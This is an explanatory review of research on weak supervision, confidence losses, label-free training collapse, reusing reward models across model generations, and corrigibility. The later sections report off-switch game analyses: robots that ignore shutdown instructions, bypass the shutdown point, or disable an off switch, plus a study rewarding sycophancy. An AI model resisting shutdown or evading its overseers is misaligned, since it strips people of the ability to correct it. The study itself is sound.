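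- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size.
- On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

A student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random errors in the labels tend to average out, but systematic errors are more harmful because the student can learn to predict them. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the teacher's errors.

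### The confidence loss

To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. Let w be the teacher's probabilities, p the student's, and ŝ the student's current answer as a hard label. The loss is

(1 − α) H(w, p) + α H(ŝ, p)

where H is the cross-entropy. This equals the cross-entropy with a single mixed target, (1 − α)w + αŝ. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. To compute ŝ, they counted the half of each batch with the highest student probabilities as "correct" and the rest as "incorrect", which suits tasks where both labels are equally common.

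Suppose the teacher assigns a correct answer a probability of 0.1, while the student assigns it 0.8, which puts it in the top half of the batch. With the teacher's label alone, the target is 0.1, and training pushes the student's logit down with a strength of 0.7. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.775, and the push shrinks to 0.025, so the student keeps its answer. Once α reaches 0.5, even a teacher label of 0 can't bring the target below 0.5, so the teacher does most of its correcting early in training. For the same reason, the student also tends to keep its confident answers when they are wrong.

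With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. On some datasets it had little effect or hurt performance, for example when teacher and student were close in size. For chess, the best method was to train a chain of intermediate models. For the reward-model data, it was to first train the student on the conversation text, without preference labels.

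The gain came mainly from copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. It nearly disappeared when Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every prompt. Average PGR was then 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting what people will say, so this failure could matter more with human supervisors than it did with small models as supervisors.

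### Losses that sharpen weak labels

Later work looked for a loss that doesn't make the student copy the teacher's doubts. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions in the ordinary loss:

H(p, w) = −Σ_k p_k log w_k

If the teacher gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, this loss is 0.51 for a student that is certain of "correct" and 0.92 for one that is certain of "incorrect". Any less certain student has a loss between these two, so the loss is lowest when the student is certain of "correct". Reverse cross-entropy in effect turns a soft label into a hard one. It equals the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖w), plus the student's entropy. That divergence alone doesn't harden the label, since it is lowest when the student matches the teacher.

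*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these losses on pairs of chatbot replies, where the model had to pick the more harmless or the more helpful one. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 settings. With Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues argue that ordinary KL makes the student copy unreliable probabilities for the wrong classes. This can't fully explain these results, because each pair had only two possible answers. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify the teacher's noise and biases.

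Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, tested flattening directly by moving each label towards 0.5 without changing which answer it favored. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy dropped quickly as the labels became flatter. With reverse cross-entropy, it stayed high even when they shrank the distance from 0.5 a thousandfold, which turns a label of 0.9 into 0.5004. The flattened label still favors the teacher's answer, but a student trained with ordinary cross-entropy is trained to output 0.5004 itself, and small fitting errors can easily hide so slight a preference.

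They also compared five losses on the same two kinds of task, with six teacher-student pairs for each. The largest student was Qwen-14B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Loss | Harmless replies | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Reverse for the teacher's least confident labels, ordinary for the rest | 95.54% | 68.38% |
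| Weighted sum of both | 95.31% | 68.65% |

Reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss each beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six teacher-student pairs on helpfulness, but each did worse for five of the six on harmlessness. Helpfulness is the harder task, so its weak labels are probably worse and the student probably gains more from copying the teacher's uncertainty and errors less closely. On harmlessness, using reverse cross-entropy only for the teacher's least confident labels worked best for every pair. These differences are all small next to the 2023 jump from 25% to 80%, though those percentages are shares of the gap recovered rather than accuracies.

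Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on the student's error that includes the student's entropy, and conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their teachers. The argument is suggestive at best, because lowering the entropy also changes the other terms of the bound. A more confident student therefore doesn't automatically have a lower error.

### Choosing which labels to trust

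One can also drop the labels that are probably wrong, instead of changing how the student learns from every label. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

Better filters seem to produce better students. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal representations to predict whether a label is correct. Students trained on the labels that passed often matched students trained on correct labels. The filter favors easier examples, which seems to help beyond removing errors, but it also means the student sees few hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) addresses this drawback by training the student on the labels that pass, then having it label the discarded questions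 and filtering those labels too.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates, for each question, whether the student can answer correctly. If so, it uses the student's own label, and otherwise the teacher's. The confidence loss instead gives the student's answer the same weight regardless of how well the student performs on the subject.

### Self-training when the inputs drift

A classifier can also supervise itself through self-training, in which it labels new data and then trains on those labels. This can help when the inputs change gradually, because most of its labels are still right after a small change.

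In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained networks to tell male from female students in American high school portraits. A network trained on photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training through the intervening decades in order, retraining at each step, raised it to 84%.

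In their theory, this requires hard labels. If a model predicts 0.8 for an image and then trains on a target of 0.8, the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. A hard label of 1 would push the prediction up toward 1.

Hard labels alone may still not change any answers. A classifier already predicts all the labels it generated, so it can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, which makes it more confident without changing its decisions. Regularization prevents this by keeping the weights small. The classifier can then become more confident only by moving its decision boundary away from the data and into the gap between the classes, which lets it follow the drift. In ordinary training, regularization matters less as data become plentiful, but here it is necessary even with unlimited data.

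The table shows accuracy after the last step. The digits rotate gradually by up to 60 degrees, and the artificial data consist of two drifting clouds of points.

| Method | Artificial data | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, regularized | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |
| Hard labels, not regularized | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Hard labels, regularized | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |

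In practice, soft labels did worse than hard labels but still improved on no adaptation, which gave accuracies of about 48%, 32% and 75%. Real training never fits the soft labels exactly, and regularization (dropout and batch normalization for the image networks) also keeps the model from reproducing itself. A later analysis, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), treats hard labels as only a small modification of the loss.

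Self-training fails when most of the classifier's initial labels are wrong. Kumar and colleagues replaced the gradual rotation with a growing share of fully rotated digits. The mix changed slowly, but each rotated digit was still far from those the network had learned to classify, and accuracy ended at 33.5%, about the same as without intermediate steps. Errors can compound even under gradual drift. In the worst case, the loss doubles every two steps, so a loss of 0.01 can reach 0.5 within 14 steps, despite unlimited unlabelled data.

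### Rewarding confidence without any labels

Entropy minimization uses no labels and trains the model to make more confident predictions, the opposite of an entropy bonus. Researchers proposed it for classifiers in 2004 and later used it to adapt image classifiers to shifted test images. With two classes, it widens the existing gap between the logits, so a prediction of 0.6 moves towards 1 and one of 0.4 towards 0. It can still correct mistakes because all inputs share the same network, so an update that makes the model more confident on a clear input may also move an unclear one to the correct class.

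In 2025 several groups applied the idea to language models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and reports gains on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow the instructions, so part of the improvement was probably better instruction following. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) used a single unlabelled problem and a few training steps, and reports gains comparable to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. One problem can teach a model very little mathematics, and the paper attributes the gain to better use of existing knowledge.

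A model can have low entropy and still give bad answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained for low entropy ended up repeating the same character whatever the prompt. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards agreement between them, which at least ties confidence to the content of the answers.

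*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why all these rewards eventually fail. It analyzes majority voting, where the model answers a problem many times and each answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward of 1. With a KL penalty of strength λ, a full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/λ), whether or not that answer is correct. If 40% of the answers agree at first and λ = 1, the share grows to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model.

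Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.

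He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in its original answer. They then trained it on six problems where the reward mostly favored wrong answers, and the model still learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. But those were the same two that had improved when trained on alone, so they were unusually easy to fix.

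How much a model gains therefore depends on what it has already learned. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), the best label-free reward outperformed a supervised baseline with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at mathematics, collapsed at once under every such reward. All the methods eventually collapsed, so the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a validation set peaked, which still required some correct answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models the collapse as a collective effect in which problems influence one another through shared parameters.

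### Trusting the teacher less or the student more

Flattening a fallible teacher lowers its confidence and sharpening the student raises the student's, but both can lead to the same decision. Suppose the student combines its own prediction with the teacher's by multiplying the odds. In the earlier example, the student's odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is correct, and the teacher's are 9 to 1 that it isn't. The combined odds are 4 to 9, which favors the teacher's judgment. Flattening the teacher with a temperature of 2 takes the square root of its odds, which leaves 3 to 1 against, and the combined odds become 4 to 3 in favor of the answer being correct. Sharpening the student with a temperature of 1/2 instead squares its odds to 16 to 1, and the combined odds become 16 to 9 in favor.

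This holds in general, because sharpening one side by a factor T gives combined log-odds T times as large as flattening the other side by T. It also holds for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, where doubling λ ranks the answers in the same order as squaring the reference model's probabilities. The two differ only in final confidence, which is 0.57 with the flattened teacher and 0.64 with the sharpened student.

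Training on a mixed target is different, because the result depends on what the teacher's label is mixed with. The table repeats the example, with a quarter of the weight on the teacher's label of 0.1 in every row except the first.

| What gets the rest of the weight | Target | Downward push on a student at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the teacher has all the weight) | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| The uniform distribution, as in label smoothing | 0.400 | 0.400 |
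| The student's own probability | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| The student's answer as a hard label | 0.775 | 0.025 |

Label smoothing weakens the teacher's signal but still pulls the student to the wrong answer. Using the student's own probability makes the pull exactly a quarter as strong, but the target shifts with the student, so the student still moves to the wrong answer, just more slowly. Only a hard label made from the student's own prediction lets it keep its answer. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw flattened labels do so badly under ordinary cross-entropy, where the student's predictions were not part of the target.

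The equivalence also requires two fixed sets of predictions. Label-free training has no teacher to down-weight, and each update strengthens the model's own predictions, which then serve as the training signal for the next update. Flattening a teacher's predictions doesn't create this feedback loop. In label-free training, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model limits how far the model drifts.

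For more confidence to help, the student must also know something relevant to what it is being taught. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used a weak teacher to train GPT-4o-mini to answer in a new style. The researchers couldn't change the model's loss, so they imitated the confidence loss by training on the student's own answer to each question as well as the teacher's. The student's answers became more accurate, because it knew more than the teacher about the facts, but they took on less of the style, which the teacher's answers defined.

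Even when the weak supervisor and the student both have relevant knowledge, weighting them better can only trade one's errors for the other's. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when the student's prior knowledge and the weak labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

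## Designing oversight signals for later systems

Human judgments are expensive to collect, so developers have good reason to reuse them. A reward model trained on comparisons of one model's answers may later train that model's successor, which can make mistakes the annotators never saw. To allow for this, developers could make the old signal less confident, change how the new system uses it, refit it, or store it in a form that lets them choose later.

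No published study appears to have used the same reward model, grader or set of judgments across several generations of models. The closest evidence comes from smaller changes, such as a policy drifting during a single training run or developers pairing a reward model with a policy from another lineage. Claims about later generations are extrapolations from these cases.

### The written reward as evidence

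*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she penalizes grass and doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through any lava it encounters.

Their robot instead treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment she had in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she really wants the weights w, given that she wrote the weights w̃, is

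P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Σ_v exp(β w·φ(v))

Here φ(w̃) counts how much of each terrain the robot would cross in the training environment if it followed w̃. The sum covers all the rewards v that Alice could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing them.

Suppose the robot can follow a dirt path of 8 cells or cut across 5 cells of grass. Alice can write a reward that leads it along the path or one that leads it across the grass, and she writes the first. Each dirt cell is worth −1 to her. If she dislikes grass, so that each grass cell is worth −2, the routes are worth −8 and −10, and with β = 1 she would make this choice 88% of the time. If a grass cell is worth the same as dirt, the routes are worth −8 and −5, and she would make it only 5% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 95% sure that she dislikes grass. Neither route crosses lava, so the weight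 on lava drops out of the formula and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

The robot is therefore uncertain mainly where Alice's reward was never used. Lowering β to 0.25 would reduce its confidence about grass too, from 95% to 66%, without making it any more careful about lava.

The uncertainty has no effect unless the robot takes it into account when planning. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, and must choose between a 4-step route with one lava cell and a 10-step detour, with a reward of −1 per step. The average weight on lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst weights it considers possible. This makes the short route worth −14 and the detour −10, so the robot takes the detour. They point out that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar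 cell that held a pot of gold.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had lava, which covered 5% of cells. A robot using the method crossed lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robots received 50 numbers per cell and no indicator for lava. The method worked about as well as before when the reward was a linear function of these numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The classifier's output also isn't a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for inverse reward design to find a reward that matched the training behavior and to estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

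The method also requires a list of candidate rewards that includes a reasonable approximation of the true one, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot. The record of which cases the designer had in mind is the part most likely to carry over. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then infers a common reward from all of them. In the lava example, a reward written for one map with lava would provide the missing evidence.

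### Doubt as a reason to accept correction

A system that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the robot's distribution. This is never less than the robot could get by deciding alone, and it is more whenever the distribution gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

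Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. All values of U within a range are equally likely. He then supposes that the person sometimes gives a misleading answer, approving a bad booking or rejecting a good one. The last column shows how often this can happen before the assistant does better by not asking. Neth calculates this figure for the second range, and the same calculation gives the figure for the first.

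| Range of U | Value of booking | Value of asking | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A less confident assistant accepts correction from a much less reliable person than a more confident one would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for people with bounded rationality: the robot leaves its off-switch working only if it is uncertain.

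Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how uncertain a robot was and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. This supports aiming for calibrated confidence, and flattening training signals only as far as that improves calibration.

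The argument also fails if the robot's doubt doesn't cover the actual mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot is supposed to learn it from a person's instructions. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects 2 or 54 from that action, both more than 1, so it ignores any instruction not to take it. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the robot can ever earn. Making the robot less sure about θ wouldn't help, because the error is in the formula.

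Even well-founded doubt may not last, and the advantage of waiting for a human decision shrinks to zero as a robot becomes certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Later systems will probably have more information that their overseers lack.

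The off-switch argument may also be hard to combine with inverse reward design, because it assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information, because it could mislead them. A robot that plans for the worst possible reward might therefore be careful around lava but still have no reason to ask about it.

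### Refitting the reward for a new policy

Developers can also adapt the reward model to the policy that it will judge. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels by importance weighting, so that old comparisons count for more if they resemble the new policy's answers. The weight of a comparison between answers A and B is

[π_new(A) × π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce A and half as likely to produce B, the comparison of A and B gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With unlimited data, training on weighted comparisons produces the best available reward model for the new policy's answers.

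They trained a policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with these weights, and continued training. At each refit, they also reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy. The table shows how often a larger reward model, which stood in for human judges, preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. Standard training used PPO, except for the 6.9B model, where it used GRPO.

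| Model and task | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with win rates of 57.0% for standard training, 62.9% after one refit and 70.4% after two.

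It is less clear that the weights were responsible for the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and also refitting the reward model raised it only to 68.6%. A second refit brought it to 71.7%. The weights were also almost equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating, which turns a weight of 2,500 into 1.008.

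Some flattening of the weights is hard to avoid when the shift is large. If a style of answer made up 1% of the old policy's output but half of the new policy's, only about three of 30,000 old comparisons would have both answers in that style. Each would get a weight of 2,500, and together they would make up a quarter of the total weight. The standard formula would give an effective sample size of about 47 comparisons. Flattening the weights makes the estimate more stable but moves it back towards the old policy's answers.

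The method also needs the probability the old policy gave each answer in the data. Developers can record this when they generate the answers, but they can't easily reconstruct it for answers that people wrote or that came from a model they no longer have. Ackermann and colleagues tested successive stages of one training run, where the old and new policies are closely related. A new generation of models would probably need more fresh comparisons and could rely less on weighting the old ones.

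### Covering more models from the start

Developers can reduce the problem in advance by collecting answers from several models. Tang and colleagues' bound for reward shift allows for such a mixture. The bound multiplies the reward model's typical error by a policy factor, which was 5.0 for the style that goes from 1% to 50% of answers. If a tenth of the original answers had come from another model that used the style half the time, the factor would be 2.1. If half had come from that model, it would be 1.15.

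This requires guessing which styles later models will favor, and it can't cover a style that no current model produces. The bound also depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, which comparisons usually don't reveal.

For testing a reward on a new policy, the same paper recommends adding prompts rather than answers per prompt, because this reduces the sampling error in the policy's average score faster. If we leave out the KL penalty, the paper's bound on this error for ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts is 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. For one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, it is 0.030. A precise average can still be wrong, because more samples don't reduce the reward model's own error.

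### Translating new cases into old ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and changes the inputs it evaluates. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The learned reward may favor paintbrushes, which leaves its value for modeling clay arbitrary. GIFT gives a language model examples of preferred and other behavior and has it infer what the person was trying to do, such as "pack art supplies". The language model then decides whether each new object serves that purpose. The reward scores objects that do as if they were paintbrushes, and the rest as if they were distractions.

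The tests covered four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects and measured how often each method identified the behavior a person would prefer. The system beat the next best method by 20% on the two more complex tasks and by 7% on the two simpler ones. Methods based on appearance or wording made mistakes such as treating a toothbrush as a paintbrush. Inverse reward design would make a robot avoid both the clay and the toothbrush, but this system can tell them apart.

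The system can also be confidently wrong, because it labels each object either relevant or irrelevant. Amin and colleagues ran the matching ten times and kept the most common result, which discards disagreement between the runs. If an object came out as relevant in seven of the ten runs, the reward could instead weight the two interpretations 70/30, or the robot could ask which is correct. Neither option has been tested, and Amin and colleagues list the system's lack of calibrated confidence and its inability to abstain as limitations.

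### Keeping votes, reasons and raw scores

A final verdict leaves out much of what a later user would need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking recent sources. The label doesn't show whether the person valued the correct name, the warning or the longer answer. The verdict will also go out of date when the office changes hands, but a recorded reason, such as "names the current president", would still apply.

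Individual votes are worth keeping because a later developer can use them to compute the majority label, the proportions or a smoothed version of either, but can't recover them from the majority label alone. If the votes are linked to anonymous annotators, developers can also check whether disagreement is random or follows differences between groups. This matters because human feedback is subjective and varies between annotators, as Liu and colleagues emphasize.

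For reward models, the equivalent is to store the raw scores and flatten them only when using them. Dividing scores by a temperature is easy to undo, but a cap erases the order of the scores above it. Storing raw scores lets each later developer choose a temperature with a small test. Suppose a reward gap of 2 used to predict that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. A developer collects 200 new comparisons of the later model's answers with gaps of about 2, and people agree with the reward model in 73% of them. A temperature of 2 matches that rate, although with so few comparisons anything from 1.5 to 2.8 is plausible. If people agreed only half the time, no finite temperature would match, and the developer should stop using the reward for such answers.

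The same sample can show whether the reward still separates the new policy's answers well enough to train it. A developer who has kept several reward models can also lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree. These recommendations are inferences from the earlier cases, since no experiment seems to have compared how well different ways of storing judgments work for a later model.

### Graders that have been through reward training

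A language model can also act as a grader, and its probabilities can serve as the signal for the next model. If reward training makes the grader overconfident, it could pass that overconfidence on. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether reward training harms calibration by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and sounding certain. On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary tuning on correct answers, and 0.103 after the sycophancy training.

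Despite the paper's title, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 for the comparison with the original model). The training may have been too weak, as Sahoo suggests, since the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training. Sahoo also cites work from 2022 and 2023 that found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback.

The experiment gives better evidence that miscalibration is fixable. Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original. A few hundred questions with known answers may therefore be enough to recalibrate a grader, at least for similar questions. The correction could fail on a later model's answers, just as temperatures fitted on clean photographs fail on corrupted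 ones.

### Rules that should stay firm

Flattening rewards is risky for rules that allow no exceptions, such as never revealing a user's password. Suppose a reference model would break such a rule in 1% of the relevant conversations, and breaking it earns 10 points less reward than following it. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal policy breaks the rule about once in 2.2 million conversations. Dividing all rewards by 5 raises this to about once in 730.

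Keeping the votes avoids part of this problem, because a unanimous judgment stays unanimous, whereas label smoothing would add doubt to it. But votes alone can't establish a firm rule, because ten unanimous votes are still compatible with up to 26% of people disagreeing. Liu and colleagues also note that comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so they don't set a score below which an answer is unacceptable.

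It seems better to enforce such rules separately and flatten only the reward that ranks the permitted answers. The system will sometimes be unsure whether a rule applies, particularly on unfamiliar inputs, but it can act strictly without overstating its certainty. If it estimates a 30% chance that a request would expose a password, it can refuse the request or pass it to a person.

Carey's example supports this separation. If the robot always obeys a shutdown command, whatever its reward, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. The working robot earns 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9, compared with a negative average without the rule. Putting the rule into the reward works less well, because a large enough reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down and achieve nothing. The separate rule is also much easier to check than a full set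 of beliefs about what people want, but it has to cover every route the robot can take. When Carey lets the faulty robot bypass the point where the shutdown command works, it does so, and the average is negative again.
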